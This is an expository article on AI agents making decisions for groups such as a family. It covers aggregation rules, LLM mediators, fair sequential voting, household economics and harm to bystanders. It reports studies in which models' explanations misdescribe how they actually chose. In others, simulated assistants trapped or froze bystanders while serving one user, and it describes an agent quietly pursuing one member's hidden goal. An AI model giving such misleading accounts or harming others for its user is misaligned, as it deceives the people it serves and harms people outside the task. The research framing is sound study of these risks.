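In the second experiment, 22 university staff imagined watching lists of clips with two friends and judged how satisfied each of the three would be. Only the product rule's list got at least 4 out of 7 from every judge for all three viewers. The worst-off rule's list was identical except that it ended with G, which was nobody's favorite, instead of I. The judges cared more than expected about whether people got to see their favorites, and Masthoff suggested dropping the worst-off rule from further study.

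These experiments were small and used one set of ratings. A disappointing clip also matters less than a disappointing holiday, because another clip follows. Still, the experiments suggest that people look for a compromise between the sum and the worst-off rule, which would be Q in the family's table.

A larger study found that the best rule depends on how the group is divided. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, showed 284 people invented groups of five with their ratings of ten restaurants, along with a recommendation. Each participant judged recommendations from only one method, on a scale from −3 to 3:

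| Method | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A language model picks a rule for each group | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Members choose in turn | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Sum | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Worst-off | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Most ratings above a threshold | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Highest single rating | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The researchers had trained the language model on earlier participants' judgments to predict how people would see each result. The model's advantage was clearest in groups split into two camps, where people thought its choices were fairer than those made by the sum. For groups with a single dissenter, like this family, it always picked either the sum or taking turns choosing.

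Overall, the differences in fairness and satisfaction between the methods weren't statistically significant, and the makeup of the group mattered much more. The participants were also outsiders to the group, and they judged each method's fourth choice because the scenario assumed that the group had already visited that method's top three restaurants.

### What language models choose without a rule

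Current models usually choose how to combine conflicting preferences without mentioning the choice. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three models two people's ratings of five options. In the main cases, maximizing the sum of the ratings favored a different option than maximizing the rating of the worse-off person. Half the cases used invented ratings and half real film ratings.

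When the request didn't say who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models recommended one option in 93% to 98% of these cases. When the user told them not to make that trade-off, they almost never did. Instead, they explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. When the user left it to them, they always picked something, but the models picked differently. The table shows how often their recommendation matched the sum's:

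| Model | Invented ratings, nothing said | Invented ratings, left to the model | Film ratings, nothing said | Film ratings, left to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Nearly all the other recommendations matched the worst-off rule. When told which rule to use, the models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials, so lack of skill doesn't explain the variation. Some of it was chance, since repeating an identical request changed the choice in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20% for Claude Sonnet 5. A family that doesn't specify a rule could therefore get a different holiday recommendation by switching models or asking again.

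*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that frontier models tend to give a confident answer even when people's stated preferences don't determine one.

A model's explanation may not reveal the rule either. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) tested four small models by having them recommend items to 1,500 invented groups and explain how they had chosen. Three of the models produced lists closest to those made by adding up members' ratings, and the fourth mostly favored items that one person rated very highly. With 25 items, Llama 3.1's lists were close to those made by adding up ratings, but 76% of its explanations cited a vague idea of popularity. With 75 items, its lists were less like those made by adding up ratings, yet its explanations described averaging the ratings much more often.

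In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) compared four older models with people on problems such as dividing several objects between individuals who value them differently. The models rarely chose the most equal division, though people often did. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently preferred equal divisions when they picked the fairest one from a list instead of working one out. So it may help for an agent to list the possible plans before it judges them.

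*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 models assign tasks to 12 simulated workers of unequal ability, and concluded that most models put output ahead of equality. But a different simple method beat them on each measure. On a scale where 1 is perfectly even, the models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while random assignment scored 0.82. Their output for a given cost was between 35 and 69, compared with 122 for a rule that always chose among the best workers so far. The models' assignments were therefore quite unequal, yet still missed much of the output that such inequality could have produced.

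### Choosing a rule and announcing it

No rule suits every decision. The following suggestions draw on the theory and the experiments above, but nobody has tested them as a set in real families:

| Decision | Suggested rule | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two options and little at stake | Majority | It is simple, and nobody gains by lying |
| A time, temperature or other point on a line | The middle favorite | Exaggerating doesn't help |
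| Small, frequent choices, such as films | Sum, while checking that the same person doesn't keep losing | A bad result matters little and can even out |
| Costs or chores that money can balance | Sum, with compensation | The group gets the best total and shares the gain |
| A large single choice, such as a holiday | Product, or sum with a floor | Both avoid a plan that makes one person miserable |
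| A project that members could leave | Product of gains over outside options | Nobody ends up worse off than by leaving |
| A risk of serious harm to someone | Rule out the harmful options, then use the worst-off rule | Other people's enjoyment shouldn't outweigh the harm |

For the family's holiday, Q ranks first under both the product and the sum with a floor. A floor is easier to explain, but the family has to set it before anyone scores the options. A floor of 5 would rule out every option except R.

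The family should also agree on a rule for choosing holidays before anyone knows who will be the odd one out, say in January. Once the scores are known, Ana and Ben have a reason to argue for the sum and Chloe for the worst-off rule, and a majority vote on the rule would give P again.

The developer can tell the model not to choose the rule by itself. A plain instruction of this kind worked almost perfectly in Du's experiment. When the family hasn't agreed on a rule, the agent should explain that P has the highest total, Q is the best compromise by the product, and R is best for the person who likes the plan least. Once there is a rule, ordinary software should do the arithmetic, so that the result is the same on every run and the explanation describes what happened.

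Announcing the rule makes exaggeration easier, though in a family a decision that everyone can check is probably worth it. It can also expose private scores, much as the choice of the cottage could expose Ben's spending limit. If the agent reports that P had the highest total but fell below the floor, Ana can guess that Chloe rejected it. Members should hear about this risk before they give their scores.

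## Reaching a plan the members accept and carrying it out

The holiday can still go wrong after the agent applies the product rule to the family's scores and announces Q. Perhaps Ben typed in Chloe's scores for her, and she first hears about Q when the agent asks for her passport number. Ana, who gave P a 10, may suspect the agent of taking Chloe's side if she sees only the result. Q may also involve an eight-hour drive that Ana and Chloe expect Ben to do, which he didn't consider when he gave Q a 7.

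An aggregation rule only combines scores, so someone still has to check that they came from the right people, explain the choice and find out who will do the work.

Leaving out some members' opinions makes a result fit those members less well, even if they never find out. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had a language model write joint statements for small groups, and sometimes withheld one or two members' opinions from it without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the statement about half a point less than the others did on a seven-point scale, though they rated its quality about the same.

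Explaining the choice may help members like Ana accept it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the possibility that people accept a result they disagree with because they consider the process fair. The agent can at least remind Ana that she agreed to the rule in January.

### Ways to reach agreement

Ana and Ben have now accepted Q, but they disagree about two details. Ana wants to spend all six days at the beach and eat out every evening, while Ben wants to hike and cook. The table shows what it is worth to each of them to get their own way, and what two possible agreements would give them:

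| | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own way on the days | 8 | 3 |
| Own way on the meals | 2 | 7 |
| Meeting halfway on both | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1.5 + 3.5 = 5 |
| Ana decides the days and Ben the meals | 8 | 7 |

Both do better by trading than by meeting halfway because they have different priorities. If Ben's values were also 8 and 2, their points would add up to 10 under any agreement, so one could gain only if the other lost. An agent should therefore gather several open questions before it settles any of them. If it settles the days first and the meals later, it will probably end up with two halfway compromises.

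Trades also give people a reason to bluff. Ana cares little about the meals, but she could pretend otherwise so that giving them up looks like a large concession. This is another reason for the agent to ask each person privately.

When there is nothing to trade, the agent may have to ask one person to give way. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a simulated group chat, where an agent plans a trip for two to six travelers played by language models. The agent can, for example, ask one traveler to take a high-speed train instead of flying. Some travelers tend to agree, and others politely refuse to give up anything they feel strongly about. The agent has to judge from the wording which wishes are firm ("I must take a flight") and which are mild ("If possible, I would prefer to fly").

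Cheng and colleagues let each traveler accept at most two compromises per conversation, so that an agent couldn't settle every conflict by asking the same obliging person. A family's agent needs a similar limit that applies across conversations. Otherwise, it may keep asking Chloe to compromise because she usually says yes to her parents.

The agent can also split the group for part of the time. In GroupTravelBench, travelers can separate for sights, meals and local transport, but they must stay in the same hotels and travel between cities together, and the agent loses points for each split. On holiday, Ben could hike while Ana and Chloe go to the beach, and nobody would have to give anything up. Splitting works only if being together isn't the point of that part of the plan. A birthday dinner in two restaurants would suit everyone's taste in food, but the group wouldn't be celebrating together.

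Compensation suits a plan that is best overall but hard on one member, such as P with side payments to Chloe. It works if money or a favor can make up for the loss and the others deliver what they promised. The agent should enter the favor in the plan as a separate step with a date.

Taking turns suits decisions that come up often and matter about equally. If Ben chooses the summer holiday and Chloe chooses a Tuesday dinner, Ben has had more say, even though each has had one turn.

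### Fairness over many decisions

The family watches a film every Friday. Ana and Ben like the same films and Chloe likes different ones, so she loses a majority vote every week. The same problem can arise in a group of any size. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out that a fixed bloc of 51% of voters wins every decision. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) warns that people who always lose may eventually stop taking part.

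Lackner proposed perpetual voting in 2020 to correct this. Members name all the options they approve of, and the option with the most weight behind it wins. Members who have often been satisfied in the past have less weight. In a version called Perpetual PAV (for "proportional approval voting"), a member who has approved of *s* earlier winners has a weight of

*1 / (s + 1)*

Suppose ties go to the parents. The first four weeks are then as follows:

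| Week | Weight for the parents' film | Weight for Chloe's film | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | Parents' film |
| 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1 | Parents' film, on the tie |
| 3 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1 | Chloe's film |
| 4 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 | Parents' film |

If they go on like this, Chloe gets one film in three, which matches her share of the family.

Perpetual PAV can produce long losing streaks because it counts old wins as much as recent ones. Suppose all three had liked the same films for ten weeks before their tastes diverged. Everyone would then start with a weight of 1/11, and Chloe would lose the next 12 votes before she won one. Lackner and Maly prove that no rule based only on the number of wins, or only on the number of losses, can put a limit on such streaks.

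Perpetual Reset does limit losing streaks. A member's weight rises by one after each loss and returns to 1 after each win. In a group of *n* people, nobody can lose 2*n* − 2 times in a row, so Chloe could lose at most three times running. But a film that everyone likes also resets her weight. After two losses she would have a weight of 3, and her parents could return it to 1 by holding a vote on such a film just before a difficult vote. A third rule, Perpetual Consensus, avoids both problems, but its weights are harder to calculate and explain.

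These rules record only whether a member approved of the result, but a running balance can also record how much each person gave up. Each week, the agent works out how many points each member would lose with each film compared with their preferred one. It then picks the film that keeps the largest of the three running totals of lost points as low as possible.

| Week | Chloe's loss from the parents' film | Each parent's loss from Chloe's film | Majority | Perpetual PAV | Running balance |
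| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Parents | Parents | Parents |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | Parents | Parents | Parents |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | Parents | Chloe | Chloe |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Parents | Parents | Chloe |
| Chloe's total loss | | | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Each parent's total loss | | | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The running balance shares the losses most evenly, but the family gives up 11 points in total, compared with 10 under majority voting and 9 under Perpetual PAV. Perpetual PAV did well partly by luck, since Chloe's turn fell in the week she cared about most. Members can also gain by exaggerating under the running balance, as they can under the sum of scores. Simple approval votes are probably enough for choosing films, but when decisions differ a lot in importance, the family needs some measure of how much each one mattered to the person who lost.

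Absences complicate any such record. If Chloe is away at a tournament, the family has to decide whether that Friday counts as a loss for her. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes having an artificial delegate vote in the absent person's place.

### Language models as mediators

Instead of choosing among known options, an agent can use a language model to write a new proposal. In 2022 experiments, Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether people who disagree would accept such a proposal. Groups of people in the UK wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. One model drafted 16 joint statements. Another used each person's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

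More than 70% of the time, participants preferred these statements to those from models that had only been given instructions or examples. About half the questions divided the group at first. In 40.8% of those cases, every member agreed at least somewhat with the same statement. Ranking drafts by the lowest score predicted for any member, instead of the average across members, made no meaningful difference, perhaps because the drafts already took both sides into account.

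The Habermas Machine added a round of criticism. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Members worked in private. As in the experiment by Jarrett and colleagues, they wrote opinions, criticized a draft statement and received a revised one. At each stage, the system drafted many statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used those predictions in a simulated election to select the best. The members then ranked the selected statements themselves.

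In 75 groups, one member served as a human mediator, with training and the promise of a bonus for writing good statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. But the human mediators weren't professionals and didn't get to revise their statements in response to criticism. Such revision seems to help, since participants preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one in 64% to 68% of cases.

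People's own views also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everybody took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But it did rise in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, whether human or machine. The machine gave minority opinions at least as much weight as the minority's share of the group. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

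*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation. It also reports Palomo Hernández's point that the choices of target, training data and aggregation method each build in a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation.

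Volpe's objection seems weaker for a family, which does have to settle on one holiday. The point about relationships seems stronger. The participants never spoke to one another, but Ana, Ben and Chloe will spend the week together and might learn more from arguing over breakfast than from a well-drafted statement. Some people may not want AI involved at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, though they didn't see what the AI would produce.

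More recent experiments have put models into live conversations. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event, with the relevant facts divided among their members. Groups with GPT-4o as a facilitator shared more information because their least active members participated more.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a facilitator can also improve the decision. In the study, 138 groups of three had to pick the best of three job candidates, and each member had some information that the others lacked. The facilitator was a model that never saw the candidates' ratings. After each new message, it rated how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for another candidate, and it stepped in only if one of these scored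 above 70 out of 100.

Of the groups with a facilitator, 56.5% agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of those without one. The result was the same whether one facilitator wrote to the whole group or each member had a private one. But members rated the shared facilitator higher, and some members with private facilitators disliked that everyone received different messages.

The results were less encouraging when there was no right answer. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had 879 people divide real donations between charities in groups of three, with five minutes to talk each time. LLM facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, though this may be because most groups already agreed closely. People still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but it didn't make the number of messages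 per member more equal.

The facilitators also affected where the money went. One charity's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with one type of facilitator than with none. Parisi and colleagues suspect that the models gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them in summaries. If Ben casually suggests spending €2,000 on the holiday and the agent includes the figure in every summary, the family may start to treat it as the normal price. As with repeated wishes, it is safer for the agent to keep one entry for each proposal.

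The two experiments from 2026 suggest that a facilitator helps most when members lack facts that others have. There is less evidence that it helps when everyone knows the facts but wants different things. The members of all these groups were strangers, with no past quarrels and no future dealings with each other to consider.

### Writing several proposals with a guarantee

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement for everybody. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, look for a short list on which every sizable group finds something it likes. They combine a language model, which can write new options, with a voting procedure whose fairness they can prove. The procedure asks the model two kinds of question:

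- How much would this person like this statement?
- Which statement would be liked best by at least *r* people in this group? More exactly, the model should write the statement with the highest possible score from the person who ranks *r*th in liking it.

Suppose a handball club with 30 families wants to offer three outings, and each family will go on one. The procedure first searches for the outing whose tenth-highest score among the families is as high as possible. It assigns that outing to the ten families who like it most, then repeats this with the remaining 20 families and again with the last ten.

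The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. With *n* people and *k* statements, each statement goes to about *n/k* people. No group of at least *n/k* people would all score the same other statement at or above a certain level while all scoring their assigned statements below it.

To prove this, suppose ten families would each give a trip to the lake at least 8, but all of them ended up with outings they score below 8. When the procedure first assigned one of them an outing, all ten were still available, so it could have chosen the lake, with a tenth-best score of at least 8. The outing it chose must have had a tenth-best score at least as high, so all ten families assigned in that round scored their outing 8 or more. One of them was from the lake group, which contradicts the assumption.

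This relies on perfect answers from the model, which real models can only approximate. Fish and colleagues therefore tested it on abortion policy. They condensed the opinions of 100 people in the United States into five statements and assigned one to each of 100 other people. Eighty-four of them said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented.

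The guarantee gives little protection to a family that needs a single plan. With *k* = 1, only the whole family is large enough to object. Holiday P would satisfy the guarantee even though Chloe scores it 1, because Ana scores it 10 and no other holiday would give her more. The procedure itself would choose R, because with *r* = 3 it maximizes the lowest score, which makes it the same as the worst-off rule. The method is more useful to a club or a large team that can carry out several plans at once.

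### From agreeing to doing

People can endorse a statement without committing to do anything. Ana, Ben and Chloe might all agree that "everyone should help with Saturday's dinner" while each expects the others to wash up. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present a consensus text as unanimous when it isn't, or use it to justify an action that people never approved.

None of the experiments with mediators and facilitators tested whether people would do what they had agreed to. The political statements didn't require anyone to do anything. The charity experiment involved real money, but not the participants' own. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe a mediator's output as a proposal that people can still reject. They also caution that even a policy with broad support may fail if people don't trust one another. They leave open whether people would take part in good faith when the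 stakes were real.

So agreement on a statement is weak evidence that a plan will work. The agent can get better evidence by dividing the plan into steps, each with a person, a time and a cost, and asking people about their own steps. A yes to "Can you wash up at 9:00 on Saturday?" is stronger evidence than a yes to "Shall we all help?" because it is harder to give. Even then, if a plan needs three people and each has an independent 90% chance of doing their part, everything gets done only 73% of the time.

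### Confirming the plan and keeping a record

Before the agent commits anyone's time or money, it should confirm the plan with each person it affects, including Ana's mother, who needs to know when dinner is. It can first make only cancellable arrangements, such as a free hold on a cottage, then make the final booking once everybody has answered. The software should enforce this order, since blocking checkout until agents had read their messages worked better than instructions alone.

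A refundable booking is often worth the extra money. If the €550 cottage has a refundable rate for €40 more, that rate is the better choice when the chance of someone backing out is above about 7%. If there is no refundable option, the agent should wait until everyone has answered before booking.

The agent also needs a record of who agreed to what, and on what conditions. For the Saturday with the match and the garage, it might look like this:

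| Step | Person | Condition | Last chance to change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive Chloe to the match and shop nearby | Ana | None | Saturday, 10:30 |
| Take the car to the garage at 2:00 | Ben | Ana is back with the car by 1:30 | Friday, 5:00 |
| Cook dinner | Ana | Chloe makes the salad | Saturday, 4:00 |
| Make the salad | Chloe | She is home by 4:00 | Saturday, 4:00 |

The record should keep what people originally wanted separate from what they have accepted. GroupTravelBench does this with three tables for each traveler: the traveler's real preferences, the agent's understanding of them, and the preferences that apply after any compromises. Without the first table, the agent might conclude that Ben likes the beach because he once agreed to it as a compromise, and plan the next holiday accordingly.

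Keeping an accurate record is hard for current models. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the best of nine models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, recorded 64% of the travelers' final preferences by the end, and no other model recorded more than 31%.

### When someone drops out

On Friday at 3:00, Ben learns that he has to work on Saturday afternoon. The agent can see from the record that only the trip to the garage needs a new driver, so the match, the shopping and the dinner can stay as they are. Starting over would let everyone bargain again over questions the family has already settled.

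The agent should therefore look for a repair that affects few people, and ask only those whose part would change. It could score each new plan as

*V − c × m*

where *V* is the plan's value, *m* is the number of people who would have to accept a change, and *c* is the trouble this causes each of them. Suppose the plan is worth 18 points if Ana takes the car to the garage, and a completely new timetable is worth 19 but changes everyone's day. If each change costs 1 point, the first scores 17 and the second 16. The agent should ask Ana, and if she says no, try to move the appointment to Monday before the garage's 5:00 deadline. It doesn't need to ask Chloe anything.

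Some changes require the agent to revisit more than one step of the plan. If Ana's mother cancels, the dinner loses its purpose, so the agent should check whether the family still wants the big shop and the meal. Chloe still needs her lift, so that step stays the same.

When members trade concessions, the agent needs to record them as a pair so that it can reopen both if one falls through. Ben gave up hiking on holiday in exchange for deciding the meals. If the house turns out to have no kitchen, he has lost his side of the trade, and the agent should reopen the question of the beach days too. The travel dates weren't part of the trade, so they can stay.

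There is little evidence on how well current agents handle such repairs. A GroupTravelBench conversation ends as soon as the agent submits a valid plan, so nobody can drop out afterward.

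## Protecting members and bystanders from the plan

A plan can serve one member at the others' expense even when everyone accepts it and does their part. Suppose Ben sets up the family's agent and writes in its instructions that the family is saving for a new kitchen. The agent then recommends the cheapest choice whenever anyone asks about a school trip, a course or a weekend away. Chloe never agreed to the kitchen and doesn't know about the instruction. The group's stated goal may only be the goal of whoever stated it, which is a serious objection to having agents serve groups at all.

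An agent that serves one user faithfully can harm everyone nearby, so giving each person a separate agent doesn't remove the danger. Economists have studied harm to group members in real families, and AI researchers have measured harm to bystanders in simulated worlds.

### Becker's family with one objective

Economists long treated a household as if it were one person with one budget and one set of preferences. They call this the unitary model. The economist Gary Becker explained how a family of different people might come to behave that way. In his altruist model, which Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker’s Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, examines critically, one member cares about his own consumption and also about how satisfied the others are. If Ben is the altruist, his utility is

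*U = W(c, u₁, u₂)*

where *c* is his own consumption and *u₁* and *u₂* are Ana's and Chloe's utilities. He also has enough money to give some to each of them.

Becker's "rotten kid theorem" holds that even a selfish child will act in the family's interest if a caring family member redistributes money among them. Suppose Ben always evens out the money in a family of three. Chloe could do something that brings her €30 but costs Ben €60. The family would have €30 less, so after Ben adjusted his gifts, each member, including Chloe, would have €10 less.

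The theorem holds only under strict conditions. Chiappori and Mazzocco (2017), in *Static and Intertemporal Household Decisions*, point out that it typically fails if children choose how much to work and care only about their own free time and consumption. These children take too much time off, even though this leaves the parent with less to share out.

The model also gives the altruist a great deal of power. Pollak (2005) explains in *Bargaining Power in Marriage* that the altruist gets the plan he likes best among those that leave nobody worse off than they would be outside the family. So even if Ben is generous, he alone decides what generosity requires.

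### The test with British child benefit

If a family has one objective, what it buys should depend only on its total income, not on who receives the money, since Ben would adjust his gifts to cancel out any change. Economists call this income pooling.

Income pooling is hard to test. Pollak describes data from Brazil in which children were healthier when their mothers controlled more of the family's income. But unusually capable mothers might both control more money and raise healthier children.

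A British reform in the late 1970s avoided this difficulty. Support for children had reached families through the income tax, so in practice it went to the main earner, usually the father. The new child benefit went to all mothers, whether or not they were especially capable, typically in cash at the post office. Opponents in Parliament said it looked like "a father disbenefit scheme".

Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, used a national spending survey to compare the years 1973–76 with 1980–90. They looked at clothing because the survey listed men's, women's and children's clothes separately, which gives some idea of who benefited. With total family spending held constant, families spent substantially more on women's and children's clothes relative to men's after the reform, a change that would not be expected if spouses pooled their resources.

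The study had no comparison group. Hotchkiss (2005), a follow-up also titled *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found that childless couples, who got nothing from the reform, had also begun to spend relatively more on women's clothes. A later analysis of household-level data found no such shift among childless couples.

A second reform, in 2003, moved British tax credits for children from the main earner's wages to the parent who looked after the children. Fisher (2014), in *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption*, made a cleaner comparison, between low-income couples and middle-income couples, whom the change affected much less. Spending patterns shifted again, which contradicts the idea that couples pool their income. The low-income couples spent more on toys and musical instruments and less on gambling. But the strongest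 effects were on things the whole family uses. Couples spent more on the home and less on holidays, so Fisher considers it unclear whether children gained overall.

Blow, Walker and Zhu (2006), in *Who benefits from Child Benefit?*, found that unexpected changes in child benefit mostly affected spending on adults' goods, especially alcohol. They infer that parents shield their children from these changes by adjusting their own spending.

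There is good evidence against the idea that households pool their income, but paying the mother doesn't guarantee that the children benefit. If the family's agent gets a €300 refund for a canceled trip, it should ask Ana and Ben where to send the money instead of defaulting to Ben's account because it's on file.

### Chiappori's collective model

In 1988, the economist Pierre-André Chiappori proposed an alternative, the collective model, in which each member has preferences of their own. It assumes only that the family reaches an efficient result, meaning that nobody could be better off without making someone else worse off. Under standard assumptions, two adults then behave as if they maximized

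*μu₁ + (1 − μ)u₂*

where *μ* is the weight of the first person's utility. The weight can depend on each partner's income, on wages or on divorce law. A model of this kind can explain the clothing data, because paying mothers directly would raise their weight.

The weight *μ* in this formula reflects how much power each person has. A shared agent also tries to maximize a weighted sum, but its weights should reflect how much each person ought to count. If the agent learned its weights from the family's past decisions, every new plan would favor the people who usually get their way.

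Pollak points out that the collective model doesn't specify what gives people power, and that efficiency is implausible for big decisions that affect future bargaining unless the partners can make binding promises. Suppose Ben could earn far more in another city, but Ana would have to give up her job. The family would be richer in total, and Ben promises to share the gain. Once Ana depends on his salary, she would have no way to enforce that promise, so she may sensibly refuse. An agent that compares only total incomes would recommend the move and treat her refusal as an obstacle.

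An agent that treats a household as one person can also misjudge how its members are doing. *Individual-Level Inequality* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2026) reviews evidence on sharing within households. In the United Kingdom, measures that ignore how couples share understate inequality in consumption by about half. In Malawi, 91% of people count as poor if we assume every household shares equally. Estimates that allow for unequal sharing put the rate at about 60% for men, 85% for women and over 95% for children. Researchers inferred each person's share from spending patterns, so these estimates depend on the model.

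An agent can also misjudge who has spare time. In Dutch couples with children in 2009, husbands spent 48 hours a week on paid work, including commuting, and wives spent 29. An agent that saw only their work calendars would conclude that the wife had 19 more hours to spare and give her the next errand. But wives also spent 36 hours on child care and housework, compared with 21 for husbands, so the difference in total work was only about four hours.

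### How serving one person harms others

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a manager whose scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and popular times. This makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet, though the assistant isn't trying to get in their way. A group's agent can do the same to outsiders. If a family's agent books the building's shared laundry room all weekend to keep the family members' options open, the neighbors will find it harder to do their laundry.

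The paper measures this harm by the influence that bystanders have over their own situation. The measure, called effective empowerment, is

*E(s) = I(A; S | s)*

where *s* is the starting situation, *A* is what the bystander does, *S* is the situation a few steps later, and *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. Suppose a bystander can step in four directions, chooses each equally often, and ends up in a different place each time. Her influence is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the directions, so that she stays put whenever she tries them, it falls to 1.5 bits. If they block all four, it is zero, because her choice no longer affects where she ends up.

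Adding up these values over an episode, with later ones counting slightly less, gives a total *J*. The harm from an assistant is the difference between the bystander's total with a reference assistant and her total with the one under study:

*D = J(reference) − J(assistant)*

If *D* is positive, the assistant has disempowered her. Calculating *D* doesn't require knowing what she wanted to do, which is useful because an assistant rarely knows a bystander's plans.

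The paper also proves a condition for harm. Some actions increase the user's long-run influence and reduce the bystander's by at least *δ*. Let *η* measure how much more often the assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, and let *ε* be the most the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The assistant disempowers her if

*ηδ > ε*

If 12 extra harmful actions each take away 0.5 units of her influence, she loses at least 6 units, which gains of up to 4 units elsewhere can't offset. This is simple arithmetic, but it shows that the assistant has to take its chances to harm someone often to leave that person worse off overall.

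### How the assistant's goal and abilities change the harm

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tested this in simulated 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk toward a goal, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. The assistant learns to help only the user. One version is rewarded for increasing the user's influence, and the other for helping with the goal it infers the user currently has.

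The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's influence | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

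The most capable assistant produced both the lowest and the highest figures. The choice of goal made a large difference for the two stronger assistants but no significant difference for the two weaker ones.

The assistants caused harm in several ways. One pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap and stayed in it. A third left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing her never helped the user. When the strongest assistant pursued the user's inferred goal, it repeatedly froze the bystander if she moved near the user. The researchers suspect it treated her movements as interference. The version that increased the user's influence expected her to move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

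The exact goal of a family's agent may not matter much to the neighbors if the agent can only suggest times, but it matters a great deal if the agent can cancel other people's bookings.

In a further test, the assistant tried to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence. Among 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result, so protecting bystanders can make an assistant less helpful to its user. The sum weighted the two people equally, but other weights are possible.

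The percentages don't estimate how often real assistants harm people. The program that generated the layouts always started with the user boxed in, so that the assistant had something to do. The bystander never complained, adapted or made a deal. Each percentage also counts layouts without showing how much influence the bystander lost.

The results also depend on the researchers' choice to compare each assistant with one that acted at random, not with having no assistant. A random assistant may free a trapped bystander by luck, which makes an assistant that leaves her alone look harmful. If a random assistant can freeze her, it presumably does so now and then, which makes the strongest assistant look better. The experiment shows convincingly that helping one person can take control away from another, and that the assistant's goal affects how often this happens, but it can't show how common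 the problem is in offices or homes.

### People with less power

Members often differ in how easily they can object or leave. Chloe can't choose another household. Ana's mother may need someone to drive her to the doctor, and a junior employee may need a good reference. Household economics offers limited guidance here because, as of 2002, Pollak noted that it had concentrated on married couples and hardly studied parents with teenagers. Members can also depend on each other. Some economists have suggested that elderly parents use the prospect of an inheritance to influence their adult children.

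Domestic abuse provides the clearest evidence of how unequal power affects the use of shared technology. For *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) interviewed three victims and 17 people who support victims in the United States. The interviewees described 39 cases in which abusers used connected devices such as cameras, thermostats, lights and location trackers to spy on or harass a partner.

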